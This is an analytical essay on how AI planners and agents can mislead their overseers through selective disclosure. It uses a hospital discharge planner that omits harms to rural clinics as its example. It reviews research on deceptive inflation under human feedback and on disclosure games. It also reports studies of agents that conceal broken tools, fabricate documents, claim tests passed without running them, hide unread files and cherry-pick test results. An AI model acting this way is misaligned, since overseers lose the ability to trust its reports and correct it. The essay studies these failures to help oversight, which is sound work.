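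Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents gain tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so the share of outcomes an evaluation covers will shrink towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. A planner that controlled staffing, transport and purchasing as well as discharges would also have many more effects to report. This argument gives every interaction equal weight, but most pairs of tools may have no important effects.

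Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the goal along the way. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and either switches the machine off or gives it a new proxy containing the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. When the nursing split is 9 to 1, the sensitivity is 1 for the clinics and 1/9 for the emergency department. The new proxy would therefore include the clinics, and nurses would move back until the split was even. This reliably improves matters only if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks. Another remedy is to make the machine hold constant every attribute the proxy leaves out, and side-effect measures try to approximate this. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

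Revision is harder with prediction records. The person in the model can see every attribute, including those missing from the proxy, but the hospital's board would have to learn about the clinics from another source, such as patient complaints. If the planner also writes the next record, it may leave the clinics out again. A yearly audit could also be too slow, since a clinic that has had no nurses for a year may not reopen. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual revision can prevent a catastrophe.

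### Feedback from people who see part of the outcome

A board that approves plans without seeing all their effects resembles an evaluator in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people compare an AI's outputs and the AI becomes more likely to produce what they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the evaluators see only part of what the AI did. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and a person judges its work from a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages, which makes a failed installation look the same as one it never attempted. If the person thinks hidden errors are unlikely enough, the assistant will learn to hide them.

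Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", meaning that the AI gets better feedback by making people overestimate its performance more. They also describe "overjustification", in which an AI does worse work to make its successes visible, for instance by producing long logs that nobody wants. They prove that if feedback favours a policy that isn't truly the best, the policy must have at least one of these faults, as long as the same events always look the same to the evaluator. Leaving out the clinics would be deceptive inflation if it made the board think better of the plan than it should.

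Training can try to correct for what the evaluator couldn't see, but evaluators with different values sometimes give exactly the same feedback. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four small simulated cases. It produced the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid its errors.

Later work tried changing the timing of feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained language models as shopping assistants that could see product details hidden from the shopper. Another language model played the shopper and compared the assistants' service, either straight after the conversation or after seeing a simulated result of the purchase. The researchers scored the real benefit as −1 if the product lacked a feature the shopper needed, 0 if the shopper bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at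 the best price. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit fell. Llama-2-7B, a small model, ended with an average benefit of −0.71 when trained on immediate feedback, compared with 0.18 when the feedback came after the simulated result.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use two assistants built on Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other trained with hindsight. Immediately after the conversation, people rated them almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers had learned whether their purchases met their needs, they rated the first 2.65 and the second 3.71. The assistant trained on immediate feedback had an average benefit of −0.16 and a regret rate of 64%, compared with 0.43 and 23% for the one trained with hindsight. The immediate ratings therefore gave almost no indication of which assistant had served people better.

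This is good evidence that training for approval can make an AI misleading, at least in small, old models. It is weaker evidence about omission, because the misleading assistants not only left out or played down bad features but also made false claims. One told a shopper that two products had 8K resolution when none did, which an auditor could catch by checking the products.

The simulated results could come from the assistant's own model of the world and still give an average benefit of 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the shopper, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting it. A hospital's board might similarly use the planner's own forecasts if it could get them separately from the proposal. But if the planner chose which simulated results to show, it would again have a reason to leave out the clinics. Hindsight also helps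 only with outcomes the simulation includes, and Liang and colleagues caution that a simple simulation may miss long chains of cause and effect.

### Silence between partners with the same goal

A planner may fail to report a harm even if it doesn't care about approval. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models a robot and a human supervisor who share a payoff but have different information. The supervisor knows how much she values each outcome, and the robot knows whether its proposed action is safe. The robot can act or ask first. If it asks, the supervisor can trust it or step in.

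In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. The retrieval is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is giving way. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is giving way, but the supervisor can't see this and puts the chance at 30%. She therefore expects the retrieval to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and would let it go ahead. Asking her first lowers the payoff by 100. If she doesn't treat the question as evidence of danger, she will approve the retrieval anyway, so the robot gains nothing by asking. It doesn't ask, and the stack is likely to fall.

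The problem disappears if the robot and the supervisor both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is giving way. The supervisor can then infer from the question that the retrieval is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot gives a 50% chance that she minds a fallen stack, but asking is worthwhile whenever that chance is above about 12%. On average, this arrangement gains 96 more per retrieval than never asking.

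Without such an understanding, the robot stays silent whenever the supervisor puts the chance of danger at 34% or less. Tong calls this region a "slab" of avoidable harm. Prediction records could make this worse, because a run of accurate records would give the hospital's board more confidence in the planner. That confidence could lower the board's estimate of the danger so far that the planner has no reason to raise a concern.

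The supervisor can correct her estimate through experience. If the bracket is giving way, 90% of retrievals end in an accident that never happens with a sound shelf, so she will soon learn that the bracket is failing. The robot can also ask now, despite the drawbacks of asking, so that she takes its next question seriously. Tong leaves open how best to combine these two ways of learning. A hospital's board would learn more slowly, because lost appointments are harder to trace to their cause than a fallen stack.

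All of this assumes the robot shares the supervisor's payoff, which makes a credible warning worthwhile despite its downside. If the robot were rewarded only for completed retrievals, a credible warning would lose it that reward, so it would do better not to warn the supervisor.

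## Can a wary auditor see through a selective list?

A board that knows its planner gains by leaving outcomes out doesn't have to assume that the prediction record is complete. If the record doesn't mention rural clinics, the board can assume that they will suffer. A planner that predicts this reaction may do better by mentioning them. If the board were suspicious enough, the planner would then gain nothing by omitting outcomes, whatever the scoring rule and however much it stood to gain from approval.

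Economists have studied this argument for more than forty years, mostly as it applies to sellers and buyers. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime than some competing models. A careful buyer will probably guess that the competitors left off the chart cost less than the salesman's model.

### How silence can give everything away

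In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that if an informed party, the sender, can prove any true claim, a sceptical receiver learns everything the sender knows. The proof works in steps, which a small example can show.

Suppose the hospital network has four rural clinics. A discharge plan may take appointments from zero to four of them, and each number is equally likely. The planner knows the number and can prove it. The board knows that the planner knows, and it likes the plan less the more clinics it expects to lose appointments.

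If every planner stayed silent, the board would expect a plan to harm two clinics on average. A planner whose plan harms one clinic or none looks better if it proves this, so it speaks up. Only planners whose plans harm two, three or four clinics then stay silent, and the board raises its estimate to three. This gives the planner that would harm two a reason to speak. The remaining silent planners average 3.5, so the planner that would harm three speaks as well. Only the planner that would harm all four stays silent, so the board can infer the full harm from its silence.

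Lou (2023) explains in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* that when several kinds of sender stay silent, at least one of them is better than their average and gains by revealing itself. Economists call this unraveling. Lou also names assumptions behind the result: everyone knows that the sender has the information, disclosing it costs nothing, and the receiver can verify it.

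None of these assumptions fully holds for the hospital's planner. Disclosure has a drawback, because a frank record makes the meeting with the board harder. The planner also can't prove in advance what will happen to the clinics, though an auditor can check a recorded forecast a year later. The first assumption fails most badly.

### When the sender may have nothing to tell

In 1985, Ronald Dye studied senders who may or may not have evidence. Only the sender knows which, and a sender without evidence cannot prove that they have none. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) summarises Dye's result that senders disclose their evidence if it is good enough and otherwise stay silent, so that they can't be told apart from senders who have none.

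In the clinics example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the planner never ran a forecast for the clinics. Planners that expect to harm two clinics or fewer still disclose their forecasts. Those that expect to harm three or four stay silent, as do those with no forecast. When a planner is silent, the board should therefore estimate that about 2.4 clinics will be harmed. This is the weighted average for two groups: the planners with no forecast, which are half of all planners and harm two clinics on average, and the planners withholding a forecast, which are a fifth of all planners and harm 3.5 on average. Even a board that reasons perfectly will then treat a plan that harms all four clinics as if it harmed about 2.4.

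A planner that predicted the lost appointments can stay silent and be mistaken for one that didn't, but this becomes harder as planners improve. If there were only a 10% chance that the planner had no forecast for the clinics, silence would lead the board to expect 3.3 of the four to suffer, and a planner with a forecast would stay silent only if it expected to harm all four. A capable AI planner can't plausibly have overlooked an obvious and important kind of harm, so its silence should worry the board more than a weak planner's would.

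But the clinics are one topic among very many. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, gives the example of new hedge funds, which trade with their own money before they take outside investors. Investors don't know when trading began, so a manager can cut early losses off the start of the record. However long a record the manager shows, the real one may be longer, so investors always have reason to be suspicious. Jiang adds that a firm can report so many measures of itself that the market is never certain it has seen all the relevant ones. Similarly, the hospital's board sees nine forecasts but doesn't know whether the planner picked them from eleven or from eleven thousand.

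### Three good signals out of fifty

Unraveling also fails when the sender can show only part of its evidence. In a model that goes back to Milgrom's 1981 paper, a sender sees N signals about whether the true state is good or bad. It can show at most K of them and can't fake any. The sender wants the receiver to believe the state is good, so it shows the K best signals.

A sender with more signals to choose from is much more likely to have enough favourable ones to show. Suppose each signal about a bad plan has a 20% chance of being favourable. A sender with three signals has a 0.8% chance (0.2³) that all three are favourable, while a sender with fifty has a 99.9% chance of having at least three favourable ones. To see what a receiver should conclude, suppose also that each signal about a good plan has a 60% chance of being favourable and that half of all plans are good.

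| Signals the sender has (N) | Bad plans that can show three favourable signals | Good plans that can do so | Chance that a plan showing three is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 21.6% | 96% |
| 10 | 32.2% | 98.8% | 75% |
| 50 | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 50% |

A receiver who knows that the sender had fifty signals won't be fooled by three favourable ones, because they leave the chance of a good plan at 50%, where it started. A suspicious auditor therefore avoids false confidence but still can't tell which plans are bad.

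A larger pool of signals can sometimes help the receiver. When the sender has ten signals, nearly every good plan can show three favourable ones, so a plan that can't has only a 2% chance of being good. As the pool grows further, almost every bad plan can show three as well, and the test stops working. Showing more signals helps much more reliably. If the receiver could look at twenty signals out of fifty, only about 0.1% of bad plans would have twenty favourable ones to show, compared with 99.9% of good plans.

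*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of these patterns for the case where the sender shows its best signals. Communication gets more informative as K rises with N fixed. If K is fixed instead, communication may improve over some range as N grows, but it becomes worthless as N goes to infinity.

### An experiment with coloured urns

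Farina and colleagues then tested the model in 2023 on 414 undergraduates at Columbia University and New York University. Half were senders and half were receivers, and they kept the same role for 30 rounds, with a new random partner each round.

In each round, a computer picked a red (good) or yellow (bad) urn with equal probability. Both urns held balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% were A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D, and the yellow urn had these shares in reverse. The sender saw the colour of the urn and N balls drawn from it, then showed the receiver up to K of them. The receiver stated the probability that the urn was red. The sender earned one point for each percentage point the receiver stated, whatever the true colour. The receiver could win 100 points, and a better Brier score for the stated probability raised the chance of winning them.

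The six treatments combined a K of 1 or 3 with an N equal to K, 10 or 50. Senders and receivers both knew K and N. Farina and colleagues analysed the last 15 rounds, after people had had time to learn the game. They measured informativeness as the correlation between the true colour and the receiver's guess, and also calculated what that correlation would have been if receivers had responded perfectly to how senders actually behaved.

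| K | N | Share of allowed balls shown | Average grade of what senders showed (A = 4, D = 1) | Informativeness with perfect receivers | Actual informativeness | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 2.31 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 3.63 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 3.61 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 2.27 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 10 | 95% | 3.24 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
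| 3 | 50 | 97% | 3.54 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

A ball that the sender held back counts as a D in the grades, and a sender who showed balls at random would average 2.50. When senders had no spare balls, they held back about a third of their balls, mostly bad ones. When they had 10 or 50 to choose from, they used almost all of their allowance, because they could fill it with good balls. With three balls out of 50, receivers' guesses had a correlation of only 0.15 with the truth, down from 0.62 with three out of ten. Across all treatments, 56% of senders showed their best balls in at least four-fifths of the rounds, and 24% did so in every round.

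Receivers grew more sceptical when senders had more choice. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average when the sender had only one ball, which is the right answer if senders always show an A. When the sender had 50 balls, their average guess after an A was 64%. If every sender had shown the best ball, an A would have been almost no evidence of a red urn, and the right guess would have been 50%.

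But receivers didn't lower their guesses enough. When K was 3 and N rose from 3 to 50, they lowered them by 28 points out of 100 for messages of the same quality, while the best response to the actual senders was to lower them by 43. Their guesses were too high on average in every treatment, by 5 to 12 points. They erred by 10 to 15 points when a sender showed nothing, and by a similar amount in most cases when a sender showed chosen balls. Mistakes about chosen balls did more damage overall because senders showed chosen balls far more often than they showed nothing.

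*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found the same weakness in a simpler game. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about missing information unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted this fairly accurately, so they withheld bad news.

In the urn experiment, a minority of senders were what Farina and colleagues call "deception averse". These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red, like everyone else, but often showed their worst when it was yellow, even though they had good balls available and earned less for honesty. They made up 9% of senders in the treatment with three balls out of ten and 17% in the one with three out of 50. Communication with 50 balls was more informative than the model predicted because a message from one of these senders was almost as good as seeing the urn.

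Deception-averse senders earned less because of their honesty. With three balls out of ten, they averaged 32 points a round, compared with 60 for senders who played close to the model's strategy. With three out of 50, the averages were 51 and 65.

### A required number of disclosures

Legislators often respond to missing information by making disclosure compulsory. In this setting, such a rule would require the sender to show exactly K signals. It would have changed almost nothing in the treatments with 10 or 50 balls, because senders already showed between 95% and 100% of the number allowed, and the damage came from which balls they chose to show.

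If the hospital's board likewise required exactly nine forecasts, the planner would submit its nine benefits. A higher quota wouldn't help much, because the planner could fill it with more easy forecasts, just as it could meet a minimum of 40. An AI can produce new forecasts with very little compute, so the pool it chooses from will usually grow faster than any quota.

Compulsory disclosure helps little even when senders have nothing to choose from. When Farina and colleagues simulated it for the single-ball treatment, informativeness stayed at 0.32. It rose only to 0.34 when they also assumed that receivers would interpret a compulsory ball correctly on average. One reason is that deception-averse senders sometimes held back a good ball when the urn was yellow, which gave receivers accurate information. A compulsory rule would have removed that information by making them show the ball.

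### An AI planner as the sender

The basic incentive easily applies to AI planners too, and boards and auditors, like the students, are probably not sceptical enough. But the experiment gave its receivers several advantages that an auditor of an AI doesn't have.

The receivers knew N, so they could reason that almost anyone with 50 balls would have an A to show. But an auditor reading nine forecasts doesn't know how many the planner made, and some planners may have made an enormous number. Gao studied this problem with a sender who has a large dataset and a receiver who doesn't know its size. If the receiver does know the size, no attempt to mislead works. If not, senders with a lot of data drop unfavourable observations until what remains looks like a smaller, more favourable dataset. The more uncertain the receiver is about the size, the more senders can gain by doing this.

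Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, reach a similar conclusion about a sender who can secretly run extra tests. In one example, the receiver takes action 0 if the probability of a good state is below one third, action 3 if it is above two thirds, and action 2 in between. The sender wants the highest action possible. Suppose a first, public test puts the probability at one half. The sender can then privately run a second test that reveals the state, and disclose the result only if it is good. This raises the action to 3 when the state is good and appears to leave it at 2 when the state is bad. But the receiver can foresee this, so a sender who shows only the first test looks suspicious, even one who couldn't have run a second.

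An honest sender can escape suspicion if the receiver knows the maximum number of extra tests. The sender can run that many uninformative tests and show all the results, which proves that it has hidden nothing. A planner could do the same only if its board knew exactly how many forecasts the planner could make. Language models can form expectations at almost any point while working out a plan, so it isn't clear what the board would count.

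The students also saw the sender's full set of balls after every round. Over thirty rounds, most people would learn from this how selective the sender is, and in many treatments receivers did grow more sceptical over time. The hospital's auditor never sees the two missing forecasts, and so can't learn this from repeated audits.

The balls in the urn were also interchangeable, whereas one effect of a plan can matter more than all the others together. An auditor can infer little from nine shorter queues about whether two clinics will close, because queues and clinics aren't repeated draws from the same urn. An auditor who knew exactly how selective the planner was might correctly think less of the plan overall and still not know which harm to look for.

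The honest minority of students is the finding that is hardest to apply to AI planners. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found in bargaining tests that AI agents don't exploit private information the way an ideal self-interested bargainer would. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that AI buyers posed as a different type of buyer at average rates of 1.4% to 4.0% per negotiation, and revealed their type truthfully about half the time. So AI planners may start out with something like deception aversion, although what agents say about their own work is better evidence of this than haggling. Training could remove that aversion. The students stayed honest even when it cost them nearly half their earnings, but a planner whose developers reinforce whatever wins approval would tend to lose any habit that reduced its approval that much.

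### Assuming the worst about anything unlisted

A board might respond by assuming the worst about any effect the record doesn't mention. This is right in the first clinics example, where silence does mean that all four clinics will suffer. If the planner can prove its claims and certainly has the forecast, the board learns the truth under this rule and blocks no good plans.

Taken literally, a rule of assuming the worst about unlisted effects would block every plan, because any discharge schedule leaves some possible disaster unlisted, such as a fire or an epidemic. The board can use the rule only for particular harms it has named, such as lost clinic appointments. Even then, the rule counts against planners that honestly have nothing to report about those harms.

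Consider 100 proposals, of which 80 are safe for the clinics and 20 are harmful. The planner has a forecast about the clinics for 70% of each group and can prove those forecasts. It shows that 56 plans are safe and discloses nothing about the other 44, which are 14 it forecasts to be harmful and 30 for which it has no forecast. Of the 44, 24 are safe and 20 are harmful, and the strict rule rejects them all. If each safe plan gains 5, the rule is worthwhile only if each harmful plan loses more than 6. If a harmful plan loses 15, approving all 44 would gain 120 and lose 300. If it loses only 5, the board gives up 120 to avoid losing 100.

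Ordinary scepticism would get both cases right, since it treats silence as bad news only to the extent that the planner is likely to be hiding something. Gao's model suggests that a board can't improve on this by announcing a harsher policy in advance. In that model, the best rule a receiver could commit to gives the same outcome as the best equilibrium, in which the receiver judges each message by who is likely to have sent it. But in practice the board has to know how often planners lack a forecast. The strict rule appeals to people because it needs no such estimate.

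Research on planning software gives another reason to doubt worst-case rules. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compared two ways for a program to plan when it knows only part of what its user wants. One chose the plan with the best worst case. The other minimised the largest possible regret, which is how much worse the chosen plan is than the best available one. The second served the user's true goals much better. A board using the second approach would approve a silent plan if it would lose less by approving a harmful plan than the 5 it gives up by rejecting a safe one. The analogy is loose, because the software was uncertain about its user's wishes and was not dealing with a planner that had something to hide.

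Suspicion also affects senders unequally. In Gao's model, the losers include honest senders with little data, who show everything they have and still look as though they are hiding something, while senders with large datasets and bad news gain. Among AI planners, this would penalise a system that made nine forecasts and recorded all nine, while a system that made thousands could find whatever forecasts the board wanted to see.

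Strict readers can also change what planners try to find out. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) analyses a sender who secretly chooses what to learn and then reports to a fully sceptical receiver. As long as the sender can prove some good news, the receiver ends up knowing everything the sender discovered. The sender influences the decision by choosing what not to discover. Suppose 60% of plans are safe for the clinics and the board demands a 75% chance of safety. A thorough forecast would get 60% of plans approved. The planner could instead run a rough check that passes every safe plan and half of the harmful ones. A pass then means a 75% chance of safety, so the board approves 80% of plans, and a quarter of those are harmful even though the planner hid nothing it knew.

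Suspicion can stop disclosure altogether. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) points out that when senders can prove only part of what they know, the outcome depends heavily on how receivers would react to messages that nobody sends. Farina and colleagues give an example in which receivers would take any ball as a sign of the bad urn. Senders then show nothing, receivers always guess 50%, and neither side has a reason to change. The students behaved nothing like this, but a board that treated every admitted harm as a sign of a larger hidden one would give its planner the same reason to admit none.

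A limited version of the rule has one advantage. If the board names the harms that worry it and rejects any plan that omits them, the planner has to either admit a harm or record a false forecast, which an auditor can check. The hospital's planner might record a 5% chance that readmissions will rise instead of its true estimate of 40%. A single audit would prove nothing, since an event with a 5% chance sometimes happens. But over twenty such plans, readmissions would rise in about eight, while the recorded forecasts implied only one.

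## Do AI systems already report selectively?

None of the studies discussed here directly tested whether AI planners report selectively. In a direct test, researchers would ask a planner in private what it expects a plan to do, then have it write a prediction record for an approver and choose the entries itself. The planner would be reporting selectively if it left out unwelcome forecasts more often than welcome ones. Some of the existing studies compare AI agents' accounts of finished work with what the agents did, and others look at which of several results an agent chooses to report, so their evidence about planners is indirect.

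### What coding agents leave out

Coding agents write and edit software for a developer, and send the developer a short report when they finish. The program that runs the agent also logs every action, such as opening a file or running a test, so researchers can compare the report with what the agent did.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, did this for SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used agents on their own projects. In the 5,115 sessions with a usable log and report, the report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. They also had a language model estimate from each report how many actions of each type the agent had taken. Its estimates scored 0.20 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match.

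Much of this omission is ordinary summarizing. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action, so even a completely candid report with four claims could cover only 7% of 59 actions. Developers don't want to read about every file an agent opened. The omissions would be selective if agents left out unflattering actions more often than others, but the study didn't classify actions by whether they were unflattering.

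Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's results on plans are more worrying. Many agents state a plan before they start. The researchers sorted planned steps, logged actions and reported claims into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They measured how much of the report's sequence appeared in the same order in the plan, then subtracted how much appeared in the same order in the log. A positive score means that the report resembles the plan more closely than the work. Across 2,327 sessions the median score was zero, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the score tended to be higher the further the work departed from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports matched the work when agents kept to their plans, but tended to match the abandoned plan when agents departed furthest from it.

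Some of this link may come from how the score works. A log with few kinds of action will match almost any plan or report poorly, so the score could rise even if the agent never looked back at its plan. The result barely changed when Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich allowed for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but that doesn't fully rule out this explanation. If the drift is real, it could mislead an audit. If the hospital's auditor relied on the planner's own account of the year, that account might be skewed towards the plan, which would make the forecasts appear to have come true.

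Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims, but their method proved unreliable. They used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim, and a person then judged 99 of the same claims without seeing the model's ratings. The model rated 67% of them as supported, and the person only 36%. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.185, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35% of all claims lacked support. The person did find some striking cases, including a report in which the agent said all tests had passed although it had only searched through the test files and never run them.

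According to the paper's abstract, there was no link between the share of actions a report mentioned and whether the developer later had to correct the agent's code, but the detailed results show a very weak one. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out 1.6 percentage points more of the actions, a difference too small to help anyone spot a bad session.

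### False claims are easier to count than omissions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked claims by hand in 435 reports from the same collection. They found that 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support, and 57 of those contained three or more such claims.

They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after developers challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. The tests and the upload were real, which made the false claim easier to believe, but the agent had uploaded the changes to the wrong place. It found and corrected the mistake only after the developer questioned the report.

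The 69% figure suggests that agents' errors usually make them look better than they should. But the way Yang and colleagues collected the claims probably exaggerates this tendency, because developers have more reason to challenge a mistaken claim of success than a claim that is too modest. Some errors did not make the agent look better, such as a report of 14 pending tasks when there were 10.

Neither figure covers omissions. Yang and colleagues checked only the claims in the reports, so a report that made only true claims and left out a serious problem would have counted as faithful. FaithDetector, the AI tool they built to compare reports with logs, would be useful against false claims. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the same underlying model given only a simple request to find them. But it also checks only the claims a report contains, so it would miss omissions.

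### Gaps that agents don't admit

To count omissions, researchers need to know what a report should have contained. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) therefore gave agents sets of files to review and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. The five tasks included auditing the security of a billing service and checking a collection of mathematical proofs. The files in each task were short enough for every model to read at once, so no agent had to skip any.

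The researchers ran 12 models for a total of 1,140 runs. They counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. The agent could have disclosed this, but in 80.4% of the incomplete runs it either falsely claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. That share ranged from 59% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

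| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 17.3% | 18.7% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 always addressed the gap, either honestly or with a false claim. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim, but it didn't mention the gap in two thirds of its incomplete runs. About a third of all the misleading reports (213 of 622) misled only by leaving the gap out. An auditor can catch a false claim by checking it against the log, whereas an unmentioned gap resembles an effect omitted from a prediction record.

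Leaving out the unread file is hard to excuse as ordinary shortening, because the prompt had asked about the scope of the review and unread files matter in a security audit. The omission also makes the agent's work look more thorough than it was.

Agents that left gaps in their reading missed more of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that read every file, by the lenient standard, missed 32% of the defects. Those that kept quiet about a gap missed 42%, and those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 77%, partly because many of the admissions came in the proof task, where the defects were harder to find. People who read those agents' reports at least knew to keep looking. But if a developer trained agents only on how many defects they found, agents that made false claims would score better than agents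 that admitted gaps.

Completing more of the work didn't make agents more candid about what they left undone. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to hand parts of the review to helper agents or forbade them to do so. Requiring helpers led to more complete reviews, but when a review was still incomplete, the report on it was misleading 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. More capable models weren't clearly more honest about gaps than less capable ones from the same company.

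These rates come from demanding tasks that Smyth and colleagues designed to expose the problem. Simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce it. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models.

The study doesn't establish why agents do this. One possibility is that people or AI graders rewarded convincing reports during training because they couldn't see whether the agent had done the work. This would be the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues described. Alternatively, agents may have learned to do this without being rewarded for misleading anyone. If the training tasks were so easy that agents always finished them, every claim to have finished would have been accurate, and an agent could have learned to make the claim without learning that it depended on the work.

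### Failures that agents conceal

An agent that can't do a task at all has more to hide. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 language models 200 tasks with a built-in obstacle that an honest agent would report, such as a broken tool for reading files or a document that didn't exist.

When the reading tool was broken, agents gave an answer without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of tasks on average. In tasks where the requested file was unreadable but a similarly named one was beside it, agents used the other file without saying so 54% of the time. When asked to download and analyse a document that didn't exist, they wrote a fake one and presented it as the download in 45% of cases. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if its answer or the fake document gave any hint that the document wasn't real.

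Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5, always disclosed when the requested document didn't exist, but it concealed the broken reading tool in 62.5% of tasks, so its honesty about one kind of failure didn't extend to the other.

Guo and colleagues also tested what made three of the models conceal more. Many of the reading tasks required a fixed answer format, such as one choice from a list. When the researchers removed this requirement, concealment fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%, depending on the model. A list of choices has no place for "I couldn't open the file". Similarly, a template for prediction records that has fields only for a plan's expected benefits might encourage a planner to leave out harms it would otherwise mention.

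Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem also reduced concealment, from 64% to 25% in one model, from 83% to 50% in another and from 78% to 30% in the third. An approver could easily give a planner the same instruction, but it would probably work only some of the time.

### Choosing which result to report

The hospital's planner had eleven forecasts and recorded nine. Similarly, an agent that runs many analyses and reports only one can mislead by that choice, even if everything it reports is correct.

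*AI scientist* systems run experiments and write papers about them without human help. They often try several methods and use an internal scoring step to choose which to report. Good practice in machine learning is to choose a method by its results on training and validation data, then measure its performance once on separate test data. If the system picks whichever method did best on the test data, the published result will overstate how well that method works.

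Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A sound scoring step would still have favoured the same candidates. Both systems instead favoured candidates with strong test scores, even when their training and validation results were weak.

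This is a clean test of selection because the researchers changed only how favourable the test results looked. But it is better evidence about how developers built the systems than about the language models inside them, since the scoring step had access to the test results.

Other choices were careless without being self-serving. Luo and colleagues asked the systems to pick four datasets from a list of 20. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, regardless of their difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty, but when the list also showed the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices at the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%. Neither system seemed to pick whichever measure of accuracy made its results look best.

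Both systems sometimes replaced the data they had been given with a smaller or invented set, and some of their papers didn't disclose this. An AI auditor that saw only the finished papers detected such problems with 51% accuracy, about as good as guessing. Its accuracy rose to 74% when it also saw the logs and code.

### Beliefs that steer an analysis

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether an agent's assigned beliefs affect what it reports. They gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The instructions described some agents as favourable to immigration and others as opposed to it, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds, then chose one to report.

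Agents with favourable views of immigration tended to report that it increases support for welfare, while those with opposing views tended to report that it reduces support. The gap between the two groups' results was 72% of the gap between human researchers with similar views who had analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection to people's attitudes. They found the same pattern in questions about coffee, social media and gut bacteria.

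In the logs, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap between their results grew as they chose which analyses to try next, and grew again when each picked one to report. A planner could likewise mislead its board at either stage, by never forecasting the effect on the clinics or by leaving that forecast out of its report.

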